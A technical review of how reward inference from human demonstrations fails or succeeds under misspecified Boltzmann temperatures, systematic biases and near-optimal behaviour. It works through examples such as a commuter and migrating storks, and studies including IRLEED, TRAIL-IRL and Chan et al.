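Suppose two people have the same Q-values, 0, −1 and −2, for three actions. One has a temperature of 0.5 and the other a temperature of 2, and each supplies half the data.

| Q-value | Chosen at λ = 0.5 | Chosen at λ = 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 50.6% | 68.7% |
| −1 | 11.7% | 30.7% | 21.2% |
| −2 | 1.6% | 18.6% | 10.1% |

An observer who assumes the pooled data came from one person with λ = 1 infers a gap of log(68.7/21.2) = 1.17 between the first two actions and log(21.2/10.1) = 0.74 between the last two, although the true gaps are equal. Assuming a different temperature would multiply both figures by the same number, so it couldn't make them equal.

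The order of the actions is still right, but the unequal gaps can reverse other comparisons. For example, a gamble with a 45% chance of the best outcome and a 55% chance of the worst has a true value of −1.1, slightly below the middle action's −1. With the inferred values of 0, −1.17 and −1.92, the gamble is worth −1.05 and looks better than the middle action.

If the observer knew who made each choice, the problem would disappear. Inverting each person's choices separately at λ = 1 gives two gaps of 2 for the careful person and two gaps of 0.5 for the other.

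### A different temperature in each state

Now suppose a single demonstrator's temperature λ(s) depends on the state. An observer who assumes the same temperature λ' everywhere infers Q-value gaps in state s that are c(s) = λ'/λ(s) times the true ones. This preserves the ratios between gaps within a state, but not between gaps in states with different temperatures.

The inverse soft Bellman operator then spreads the error. Repeating the earlier derivation for a constant temperature, with V as the true soft value, v' as the inferred one and w = v' − cV, gives

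r'(s,a) = c(s) r(s,a) + w(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) [c(s) − c(s')] V(s').

If c is constant, the last term vanishes, leaving the true reward multiplied by c, plus shaping. Otherwise, the last term remains because the observer subtracts the next state's value on the next state's scale.

In the two-state example, the demonstrator chooses to stay 80% of the time when in A and 50% of the time when in B, with γ = 0.5. Suppose its temperature is 1 in A and 0.1 in B, and the observer knows that staying earns zero reward but assumes a temperature of 1 in both states.

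| | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1.232 | 0 | −0.154 |
| Inferred reward | 0 | −1.856 | 0 | 0.470 |

The observer has the right temperature in A but still infers the wrong reward for moving from A to B. It estimates B's soft value as 1.386 instead of 0.139, and half of that error carries over into the inferred reward.

The ranking of policies also changes, even in the original environment. For a demonstrator in B, staying there forever is better by 0.154 than moving to A and staying there. Under the inferred reward, moving is better by 0.470. Assuming another constant temperature would only multiply 0.470 by a positive number, and choosing another compatible reward would leave it unchanged.

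If rewards are unrestricted, we can't infer these temperatures from data in one environment, because some reward fits the data whatever positive λ(s) we choose in each state. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates each demonstrator's expertise in each state and uses the estimates to imitate the better parts of each person's behaviour. However, the researchers had not yet compared their estimates with the true levels in environments where expertise varies by state.

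### Assuming noise when the errors are systematic

People also make errors that no temperature describes. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with several such biases, each produced by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, myopic demonstrators discount the future too heavily or plan only a few steps ahead, and optimistic ones overestimate the probability of good outcomes.

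The experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. The observer started with 64 equally likely candidate rewards and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule after watching up to 30 steps. Performance was measured by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer finally gave to the true reward. An observer who ignores the data scores log 64, or about 4.16.

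Chan and colleagues compared observers who knew the demonstrator's bias with observers who assumed Boltzmann choice at λ = 0.1. Their Boltzmann demonstrator values a state by the average result of its own noisy choices, with no entropy bonus, so it differs from both the soft-optimal policy and the Boltzmann policy over Q\*. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did, both in the random environments and in a driving simulation. In some cases, the observer would have done better to keep the prior.

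In one of their examples, a myopic person in a small grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes far-sighted but noisy choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. More demonstrations of this kind would make the observer more confident in the mistake.

Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann choice. Even mistaking one kind of myopia for the other did less harm than assuming Boltzmann choice. But the Boltzmann observers' temperature was fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how much fitting it would have helped.

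### Fitted against default temperatures

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested fitted temperatures directly. Their simulated people gave feedback about a 10-by-10 grid in which each of four tile colours had its own reward. They gave demonstrations, compared two paths, or made emergency stops, halting a robot at some point along its planned path.

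The researchers fitted the temperature by giving each simulated person four known reward functions and collecting five pieces of feedback on each. They then used five new pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward. They compared the results with inference that assumed λ = 1 and inference that used the true temperature. The main measure was normalised regret, which is 0 if planning with the inferred reward works as well as planning with the true one, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random.

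For all three kinds of feedback, the fitted temperature did about as well as the true one. The default of λ = 1 did much worse when it was too low, because people were noisier, but little or no worse when it was too high, because they were more consistent.

The earlier example with two candidate rewards for the commuter shows the same asymmetry. An observer who assumes a third of the correct temperature gives the true rewards a probability of 32% instead of 72%, and more data makes the error worse. An observer who assumes three times the correct temperature still gives them 64%, and becomes certain of them with more data.

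Ghosal and colleagues proved part of this in general. If someone chooses an option that is worse than the best by g, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−g/λ'), which shrinks rapidly as the assumed temperature λ' falls. They also argued that a high assumed temperature is safe with a perfect demonstrator, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any temperature. Their proof of this second claim is incomplete. It shows that the demonstrator's choice is the best one under the true reward, but another reward with a larger difference between the options would make the same choice more probable. The experimental evidence for the asymmetry is therefore stronger than this part of the theory.

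The asymmetry depends on the measure. When the assumed temperature was too high, the squared error of the inferred reward rose but the regret didn't. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this is because adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Averaging probably contributes too. The candidate rewards were vectors of length 1, and the observer reported their probability-weighted average. A higher assumed temperature spreads the probability over more candidates, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If the average points in the true direction but is half as long as the true reward, the squared error is 0.25 and the regret is zero.

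### Fitting a temperature to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated demonstrators biases like those in Chan and colleagues' study, along with noise at λ = 1. The default observer assumed this noise level, so its only error concerned the bias. Fitting the temperature still reduced regret for myopic demonstrators and for those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default, 0.11 (0.08) with a fitted temperature and 0.05 (0.10) with a perfect model of the biases.

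Fitting the temperature on known rewards did not help with optimistic demonstrators, because the temperature that best described them varied with the reward they were pursuing. A consistent temperature was not enough to identify the reward either. For extremely myopic demonstrators, the fitted temperature hardly varied and the Boltzmann model described their behaviour well, but it did so about equally well under every candidate reward.

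The researchers also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards. They made the demonstrations difficult on purpose, with a marker that kept sliding and moved six times a second. A temperature fitted to four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values may be too small if the test treated the trials as independent.

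A single default temperature therefore distorts both which questions the observer asks and how they interpret the answers. In one simulation, the true temperature was 10 for demonstrations and 0.1 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for both. The default did harm mainly by leading the observer to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. When the default was too low for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, misinterpreting the answers did more harm than asking for the wrong kind.

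Instructions can also change how consistently people choose. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that first collects demonstrations without guidance, then asks the person to focus on features that the first set left unclear. The method gives the two sets different rationality coefficients, with a separate value for each feature, because people attend to different things after the instruction.

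### A temperature for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own temperature. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Horter and colleagues ask another language model to estimate the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simple one. In terms of the temperature, their formula is

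λ = 1 + exp(k(D − θ)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the temperature rises around it. A choice that appears unbiased has a temperature near 1, and one that appears biased has a higher temperature and so less influence on the reward.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000. They constructed the preference labels themselves and normally made the biased answer win three times out of four. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

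Raising the temperature of a biased choice can weaken its influence but can't turn it into evidence for the other response. Suppose four people compare the same two responses and three prefer the biased response. The most likely reward then favours the unbiased response only if the temperature of the three biased choices is more than three times that of the fourth. If five of six people preferred the biased response, the ratio would have to exceed five. The correction therefore depends on how well the language model detects bias.

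These temperatures weight the evidence according to a judgement from outside the data, and don't describe how a person chooses. Because λ depends on the answer the person gave, the probabilities of the two possible answers needn't add up to 1. For example, suppose the unbiased response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, and the temperature is 1.11 if the person chooses the unbiased response and 10 if they choose the other. The formula then gives probabilities of 86% and 45%, which add up to 131%.

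### A temperature for each demonstrator

Pooling data can also limit how well an imitator performs. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, point out that maximum-entropy methods match the average features of the data, so if every demonstrator contributes equally, the resulting policy earns only the demonstrators' average reward.

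One remedy is to set each demonstrator's temperature in advance, based on their stated suboptimality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses this baseline. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, instead estimates the temperatures from the data. It assumes that demonstrator i is soft-optimal at temperature λᵢ for the reward r + εᵢ, where r is the shared reward and εᵢ is the demonstrator's bias. When IRLEED updates the shared reward, it weights each demonstrator's data by 1/λᵢ, so more consistent demonstrators have more influence.

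In 121 versions of a grid problem, each with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those learned from pooled data. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators had large biases and little noise, which means that much of it came from the bias terms rather than the separate temperatures.

Beliaev and Pedarsani built IRLEED by adding temperatures and biases to IQ-Learn, so IQ-Learn is the natural comparison. Tests on two control tasks varied noise and bias separately. The table shows average scores relative to the best demonstrator.

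| Demonstrators | CartPole, IQ-Learn | CartPole, IRLEED | Lunar Lander, IQ-Learn | Lunar Lander, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, unbiased | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Consistent, biased | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Noisy and biased | 0.97 | 1.55 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The CartPole methods could interact with the environment, while the Lunar Lander methods learned only from recorded data. The gains with noisy, unbiased demonstrators are modest. On CartPole there was little room for improvement because the best of these demonstrators already scored 500, the same as the best of the clean ones.

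Better imitation doesn't mean that the estimated temperatures or shared reward are right. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, we can infer at most k numbers from each demonstrator's behaviour, which are the weights of r + εᵢ divided by the temperature λᵢ. N demonstrators therefore give us at most Nk numbers, too few to determine the model's Nk biases, k shared weights and N temperatures. For example, we can add any amount to the shared reward and subtract it from every demonstrator's bias without changing any behaviour.

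Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several best fits. In their practical version, they choose among these fits by penalising the size of the biases, so a mistake that every demonstrator makes will tend to end up in the shared reward. They examined the recovered reward only in the grid problem.

### Sorting storks by reward and temperature

IRLEED requires a record of who gave each demonstration. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) removes this requirement. Its model has K rewards and H temperatures, and each recorded journey comes from an unknown combination of one reward and one temperature.

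A long enough journey gives evidence of the demonstrator's temperature. In the pooling example, a randomly chosen person takes the best action 69% of the time. If we see that person take the worst action, they are probably the noisier of the two, and their chance of taking the best action next falls to 53%. Earlier choices by a single soft-optimal demonstrator would not help predict its next one in this way.

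To give each combination a unique description, Zhu and colleagues require the rewards in each state to average zero, which removes the free values v(s). They also require each reward function to have a root-mean-square size of 1, which removes the common scale of reward and temperature. For the original two-state demonstrator with λ = 1, the centred rewards are 0.637 and −0.637 in A and 0.056 and −0.056 in B, and their root-mean-square size is 0.452 with all four weighted equally. Dividing the rewards and the temperature by this size gives rewards of ±1.41 in A and ±0.12 in B, and a temperature of 2.21.

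With these conventions, they proved that sufficiently long journeys determine the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each combination of reward and temperature, if the transitions are known and every state can be reached from every other. They also proved that a mixture of KH different rewards at one shared temperature can't reproduce a mixture of K rewards and H temperatures if H is at least 2 and every combination occurs.

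The second result depends on the rule that all rewards have the same size. A reward r at temperature 2 produces the same behaviour as r/2 at temperature 1. If rewards could differ in size, KH rewards at a single temperature would reproduce the mixture exactly. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether one group chooses less consistently than another or cares less about the same goal.

In simulations with two rewards and temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, the estimates approached the true values as journeys became longer. The two-temperature model predicted new journeys better than a model with four rewards and one temperature, but by only about 0.002 in log-probability per action, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 9 over a journey of 1,000 actions. Across five kinds of simulated data, the method identified the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of runs.

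Zhu and colleagues then analysed the autumn migrations of 79 white storks, using 140 journeys and 10,343 daily movements. They divided the migration corridor into 7,893 cells, with nine actions (moving in one of eight compass directions or staying put). The reward depended on position and on whether the bird stayed in the same cell. They chose the numbers of classes using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours good fit and penalises extra parameters. The table shows how far some candidates were from the best score.

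| | 1 temperature | 2 temperatures | 3 temperatures | 4 temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rewards | 179.1 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 21.9 |
| 4 rewards | 198.2 | 24.7 | 0 | 13.8 |
| 5 rewards | 204.0 | 47.4 | 24.8 | 5.7 |

The best model had four rewards and temperatures of 0.544, 0.801 and 1.048. The evidence for more than one temperature is strong, given the rule about equal sizes, but three rewards fit almost as well as four. The theorem gives 189,431 steps as a sufficient journey length for this model, but the average journey had only 74. Shorter journeys may be enough, especially with such a simple reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

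Two of the rewards favoured flying southwest, one favoured staying in the north and one favoured going further south. The birds in the group that flew most directly southwest had an average age of 0.17 years, compared with 2.40 for those that stayed in the north. Of the 45 journeys assigned to the second southwestern reward, 40 had the highest temperature, while 17 of the 23 assigned to the first had the lowest. Because every reward has the same size by convention, a higher temperature could reflect weaker preferences as easily as less consistent choices.

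Birds with higher temperatures also tended to fly further ahead of the others. On a scale from 0 at the back to 1 at the front, the birds with the highest temperatures scored about 0.25 higher than those with the lowest. Zhu and colleagues relate this to earlier research on storks, in which leading birds flew irregularly as they searched for rising air and the others followed their movements. If that explanation is right, the irregular flight had a purpose, and it appeared as randomness in the model because the reward had no term for finding rising air.

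### What a fitted temperature measures

The same thing can happen with the commuter. Suppose one day in five is dry, and the commuter always cycles on dry days and takes the train on wet ones. The train's Q-value is 2.5 higher than cycling's on wet days and 1.5 lower on dry days, so its average advantage is 1.7. An observer who knows this average but doesn't record the weather will fit a temperature of 1.23 to the 80/20 split, even though the commuter never chooses at random.

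Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, showed that a robot can infer a high temperature from a perfect demonstration if it hasn't considered the demonstrator's goal. Their robot arm carried a cup and considered only three possible concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. From a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right goal and a low temperature. From a real person's imperfect demonstration of the same goal, it inferred the right goal and a somewhat higher temperature. They then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the three concerns. The robot could not tell which goal the demonstrator had, and it inferred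 the highest temperatures available, above the one it inferred from the imperfect demonstration.

Bobu and colleagues treat a high fitted temperature as a warning that the robot's list of goals may be incomplete, in which case the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the correction. The warning works because the list is short and they fix the overall size of the reward. If rewards were unrestricted, one could find a reward to fit any given policy at any temperature, so a high temperature would not be evidence of a missing goal. They acknowledge a milder form of this problem, in which a robot with a richer list may explain an unfamiliar goal fairly well and mistake the remaining discrepancy for slight noise. They expect that exposing the error would take many more demonstrations.

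Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a fitted temperature can improve inference even when it measures something other than rationality. Their biased demonstrators all had a temperature of 1, yet fitting a different value often reduced regret, though it failed for the optimistic demonstrators. The method works only if the unmodelled influence has similar effects in the fitting data and in the new task. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

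Beliaev and Pedarsani's IRLEED separates bias from noise, which helps when people's biases differ, but an influence that all the demonstrators share and the model omits can still raise everyone's fitted temperature. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding weather, habitat and interactions between birds to future models. If including rising air in the model lowered the leading storks' fitted temperature, that would be evidence that they had been searching for rising air.

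Recording the weather would reduce the commuter's fitted temperature to zero and change what a helpful booking service should do. Without the weather, the service would model the commuter as usually preferring the train and sometimes making mistakes, so it would book the train every day. This would leave the commuter worse off by 1.5 on every dry day.

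## What happens as behaviour approaches deterministic optimality

As a demonstrator's temperature falls towards zero, its behaviour approaches that of a perfect agent. An observer with unlimited data can infer the difference in value between any two actions in a state at every positive temperature, but at zero can infer only which action is better. An observer with limited data loses this information gradually, and most of it is gone long before the temperature reaches zero.

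### The limit with unlimited data

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q is the soft Q-function and V the soft value. Suppose each state has k actions, and let V\*(s) be the largest Q\*(s,a), the most reward the demonstrator could expect from state s. The entropy bonus at each step lies between zero and λ log k. Adding up the discounted bonuses gives

0 ≤ V(s) − V\*(s) ≤ λ log k / (1 − γ).

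The soft Q-function exceeds Q\* by γ times the average of this difference over next states. Both differences shrink to zero with λ, so

λ log π(a|s) → Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s).

The limit is zero for the best actions. For any other action, it is negative, with a magnitude equal to how far that action falls short of the best. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, the left side is within 0.07 of its limit.

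The table shows this for the commuter, for whom the train is better by 1.7. The last column gives the gap inferred by an observer who keeps assuming a temperature of 1.23.

| True λ | Cycles one day in | λ log π(train) | λ log π(bicycle) | Gap inferred at λ' = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 5 | −0.28 | −1.98 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 31 | −0.02 | −1.72 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 4,916 | 0.00 | −1.70 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 24 million | 0.00 | −1.70 | 20.9 |

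An observer who knows λ infers a gap of 1.7 in every row. As λ approaches zero, the log-policy reward, λ log π(a|s), approaches Q\* − V\*. This is the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V\*, so it ranks policies correctly. A perfect agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how far each action it never takes falls short of the best one, so the rewards that fit it can set each shortfall freely. A nearly perfect agent's rare mistakes determine all these shortfalls, leaving only one free value per state.

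At λ = 0 the formula breaks down, because the probability of a worse action is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and zero times minus infinity has no definite value. When λ is just above zero, different gaps still produce different policies, but the differences are tiny. At λ = 0.1, a demonstrator takes an action whose Q-value is 1 below the best about once in 22,000 visits, and one whose Q-value is 3 below the best about once in 10 trillion. With unlimited data, we could tell these frequencies apart, but at λ = 0 both are exactly zero.

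If the observer holds λ' fixed while λ falls towards zero, the inferred gap is λ'/λ times the true gap and grows without bound. The ranking of policies remains correct at every positive λ, as it does for any constant temperature error, but at λ = 0 no finite reward fits the behaviour.

### Which optimal policy the demonstrator approaches

If each state has a single best action, the policy converges to taking it as λ approaches zero. When actions tie for best, their probabilities can remain unequal, because the policy depends on Q/λ and a difference in soft Q-values that shrinks in proportion to λ has the same effect however small λ becomes. In the earlier example with no rewards, the demonstrator chose between two equally good actions with probabilities of 73% and 27% at every temperature, so these are also the probabilities in the limit.

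Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the policy converges in every problem with finitely many states and actions. They penalise departures from a reference policy. If the reference is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, and the limit is the optimal policy with the highest average entropy.

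The proof is short. Let J(π) be a policy's average discounted reward and H(π) its average entropy. Let π\* be any policy that maximises J, and π_λ the soft-optimal policy, which maximises J + λH. Then

0 ≤ J(π\*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ[H(π_λ) − H(π\*)].

The soft-optimal policy therefore has at least as much entropy as every optimal policy. As λ falls to zero, the right-hand side does too, so any limit of π_λ must be optimal and have the highest entropy of any optimal policy. Only one set of visit frequencies attains that maximum, so there is only one limit.

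This policy can be far from uniform. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the demonstrator chooses between two equally good actions. The first leads to a state the demonstrator never leaves, where two actions are always equally good. The second leads to a similar state, except that one of the two actions is always clearly worse. In the first state, the demonstrator receives an entropy bonus of λ log 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 6.93λ. In the second, it receives almost none at low temperatures. After one more step of discounting, the difference is 6.24λ, so the demonstrator chooses the first action exp(6.24), or about 512, times as often as the second. In a three-state example with the same discount factor, Jhaveri and colleagues found that soft Q-learning ended up taking only one of two optimal actions.

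An observer who correctly assumes soft optimality attributes the 512-to-1 preference to later entropy bonuses. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy over Q\* wrongly infers that the first action is better by 6.24λ. This error shrinks to zero with λ if the observer knows λ, but stays at 7.7 if the observer keeps assuming λ' = 1.23.

Jhaveri and colleagues also give a method, the temperature decoupling gambit, for reaching the uniform policy over optimal actions. The agent computes its soft Q-function at one temperature, σ, and chooses actions at a higher one, τ, with both temperatures and the ratio σ/τ going to zero. The soft Q-values of tied actions differ by an amount proportional to σ, so the difference divided by τ also goes to zero. If σ = τ² in the example above, the agent takes the first action 65% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 52% at τ = 0.01. Setting σ = τ gives the soft-optimal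 policy, and setting σ = 0 gives the Boltzmann policy over Q\*. Belomestny and colleagues remark in passing that the soft-optimal policy approaches a uniform distribution over the best actions. This is true of the Boltzmann policy over Q\*, but not always of the soft-optimal policy.

The choice among optimal policies can matter because policies with equal average rewards may carry different risks. In another of Jhaveri and colleagues' examples, one action gives a total reward of 2 for certain, and another gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. With decoupling, a designer can also discourage an action by giving it a low probability in the reference policy. The agent will then rarely take that action when an equally good alternative exists. Without decoupling, the agent may still take it often if it leads to states where following the reference policy is optimal.

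Researchers know less about continuous problems. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the soft Q-function still converges, but its limit can be lower than Q\*. Suppose an action can be any number between 0 and 1, and only ½ earns a reward. A soft-optimal agent with a uniform reference policy chooses ½ with probability zero at every positive temperature, so the reward doesn't affect its soft value, and an observer could never infer the reward from its choices.

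It is an open question whether the policy itself converges in continuous problems. Even if the visit frequencies converged, the action probabilities in individual states might not. The guarantee for decoupling covers some continuous problems, but it requires the reference policy to give the exactly optimal actions at least some fixed probability. A problem with a single best steering angle among infinitely many fails this condition. The guarantee also doesn't establish how low the temperatures must be to get within a given distance of the limit.

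### How many decisions an observer needs

With limited data, the observer has to wait for the demonstrator to make mistakes. If two actions differ in Q-value by Δ, the demonstrator takes the worse one about once in 1 + exp(Δ/λ) visits. That is about once in 4 visits at λ = Δ, once in 149 at λ = Δ/5 and once in 22,000 at λ = Δ/10. At λ = Δ/10, the commuter would cycle about once in 94 years of working days.

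Suppose the demonstrator visits the state n times and takes the worse action in a fraction p̂ of them. An observer who knows λ estimates the gap as λ log[(1 − p̂)/p̂]. If the true probability is p, the standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small error in p̂ changes the log odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much, so the standard error of the gap is about λ/√(np(1 − p)). Substituting p = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/λ)) gives

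standard error ≈ 2λ cosh(Δ/2λ)/√n, where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2.

At high temperatures, cosh is close to 1 and the error is about 2λ/√n, because nearly random choices say little about Δ. At low temperatures, the error grows roughly as λ exp(Δ/2λ). Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

(Δ/2λ) tanh(Δ/2λ) = 1,

and the solution is Δ/λ = 2.4. The ideal demonstrator therefore takes the better action about 92% of the time. The table shows how many decisions bring the standard error down to a tenth of the gap.

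| Temperature | Better action taken | Decisions needed | Expected number of worse choices among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10Δ | 52.5% | 40,100 | 19,000 |
| 2Δ | 62.2% | 1,702 | 643 |
| Δ | 73.1% | 509 | 137 |
| Δ/2.4 | 91.7% | 228 | 19 |
| Δ/5 | 99.3% | 602 | 4 |
| Δ/10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 1 |

The estimate in the last row is too optimistic because the approximation needs several examples of each choice, and when only one mistake is expected, there is a 37% chance of seeing none. The commuter, with λ = 1.23, is close to the ideal. After a year of 233 working days, the standard error on the gap of 1.7 is 0.2.

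No single temperature suits every decision. A Q-value gap of 1 is easiest to estimate at λ = 0.42, and a gap of 10 at λ = 4.2. In multi-step problems, a low temperature also limits which states the observer sees. If only a rare action leads to a state, the observer learns nothing about preferences there until the agent takes that action.

The choice of anchor also matters more at low temperatures. The observer calculates soft values from the discounted sum of −λ log π(anchor|s) along the path produced by repeating the anchor action. These terms are close to zero and easy to estimate if the demonstrator nearly always takes the anchor action. If the anchor is a rare action, the observer must estimate each term from a handful of the demonstrator's mistakes, and the estimation errors accumulate over the path.

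### When noise helps

Chan and colleagues found in simulations that imperfect demonstrators can be more informative than perfect ones. In their random environments, when the observer had the right model and watched 30 steps, a Boltzmann demonstrator with λ = 0.1 led to significantly better inference than a perfectly rational one. At least one setting of every other bias they tried did too, except a distorted perception of gains and losses. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, as the standard-error formula would suggest for noise.

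They also proved that the advantage can be as large as possible. Suppose one action earns a reward θ, a whole number between 1 and some maximum, and the other earns nothing. A rational agent always takes the first action, so its policy contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann agent's policy is different for every θ, so an observer who knows the policy exactly can identify θ, no matter how many possible values there are.

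The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy, but estimating it from observed decisions can take a very long time. At λ = 1, if the true θ is 1, about 36 decisions are enough on average for the log-likelihood to favour θ = 1 over θ = 2 at odds of 20 to 1. If the true θ is 10, the same level of evidence for θ = 10 over θ = 11 takes about 180,000 decisions.

Chan and colleagues' driving simulation shows that a better driver can reveal less about its reward. The observer considered four equally likely rewards, which gave different weights to keeping a target speed. The observer's log loss was 0.690 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.824 for five steps and 1.383 for seven, compared with 1.386 if the observer had learned nothing. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, while the more short-sighted drivers left the road to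 overtake when the weight on speed was large enough.

This result comes from short-sightedness rather than noise, and the observer knew how far ahead each driver planned. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to give demonstrations that are informative but suboptimal. An observer who misunderstood the purpose of such a demonstration could easily draw the wrong conclusion, as in their tests where the observer used a wrong model.

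### Actions the demonstrator never takes

Suppose the true gap is 1, λ = 0.1 and the observer records 1,000 decisions. There is a 96% chance that the worse action never appears. If it never does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite, because raising the gap always makes the record more probable. A program that searches for the best fit step by step will keep raising its estimate, so the inferred gap depends on when the program stops.

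The record still contains some information about the gap. If the worse action had a probability above 0.3%, it would have appeared at least once with a probability of more than 95%. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap is therefore probably at least 0.58. As under exact optimality, the observer has a lower bound but no upper bound, though the lower bound is now 0.58 instead of zero.

To report a single number, the observer has to add something to the data. One common method adds half an observation to each count, which gives an estimate of λ log(2n + 1), or 0.76 in this example. The estimate keeps rising as the observer sees more decisions without a mistake.

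A Bayesian observer adds a prior. The table shows the average gap after 1,000 decisions without a mistake, for normal priors centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 8.5 |

The true gap is 1 in every row. The data rule out small gaps, and the prior determines how far above them the estimate goes. A penalty on large rewards has a similar effect, as does a minimum probability for every action, which Belomestny and colleagues assume for all the policies they consider. With two actions, a minimum of α limits the gap to λ log[(1 − α)/α]. If α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the observer can't infer a gap above 0.69, however much data arrives.

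### Error bounds that give rare actions little weight

Belomestny and colleagues proved bounds on the error in estimating the least-squares reward, the compatible reward with the smallest average square. They first estimate the policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty. If the set of candidate policies includes the true one and there is no penalty, the average squared error is, with high probability, at most roughly

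λ² log²(1/α) × D log(N/α) × τ/N.

Here N is the number of decisions, D measures the complexity of the set of policies, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the demonstrator's position no longer depends on where it started.

With a fixed amount of data, the bound rises at very low temperatures, despite its factor of λ². As the temperature falls, α has to fall too, or the set would exclude the true policy. If the largest gap between actions is Γ, the probability of the worst action is about exp(−Γ/λ), so λ log(1/α) tends to Γ and the first part of the bound tends to Γ² instead of zero. Meanwhile, the factor log(N/α) eventually grows as Γ/λ. The mixing time can also rise, for example if the demonstrator prefers to stay where it is and moves only by mistake.

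They also studied soft Q-functions that vary smoothly with a d-dimensional state. For a smoothness of β (roughly, the number of derivatives) and enough data, the squared error is at most proportional to

(λ²kτ/N)^(2β/(d + 2β)),

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. They proved a lower bound with the same dependence on λ and N, so no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The number of dimensions has a large effect. With β = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as much in ten.

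Lowering the temperature λ affects this rate in two ways. It makes the policy harder to estimate, because action probabilities change more abruptly from one state to another. But the observer then multiplies the log-probabilities by a smaller λ, which more than compensates for the harder estimation.

These rates improve as λ falls, while the standard error of a gap grows exponentially. Both results hold because Belomestny and colleagues weight the error in each reward by how often the demonstrator takes the action. For two actions in one state, the squared error in λ log π is about λ²(1 − p)/(np) for the worse action and λ²p/[n(1 − p)] for the better one. Weighting these errors by the action probabilities, p and 1 − p, gives a total of λ²/n, whatever the gap.

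An observer can therefore score well on this measure while badly misjudging a rare action. Suppose the observer with the widest prior infers a gap of 8.5 when the true gap is 1. The demonstrator takes the worse action only once in 22,000 visits, so the weighted root-mean-square error is about 0.05. The error hardly affects predictions of behaviour as long as nothing changes. But if someone penalises the better action by 2, the demonstrator will switch to the other action, and the observer will wrongly predict no change.

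### Small errors and new environments

When rewards are close to zero, a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Inference from nearly deterministic behaviour is also prone to error, but for a different reason.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and the demonstrator has three actions, with the Q-values of the second and third lower than that of the first by 1 and 1.2. It takes the second with probability 0.000045 and the third with probability 0.000006. An observer who swaps these two probabilities gets each wrong by only about 0.00004. If the first action then becomes unavailable, the demonstrator will choose the second 88% of the time, while the observer will predict 12%.

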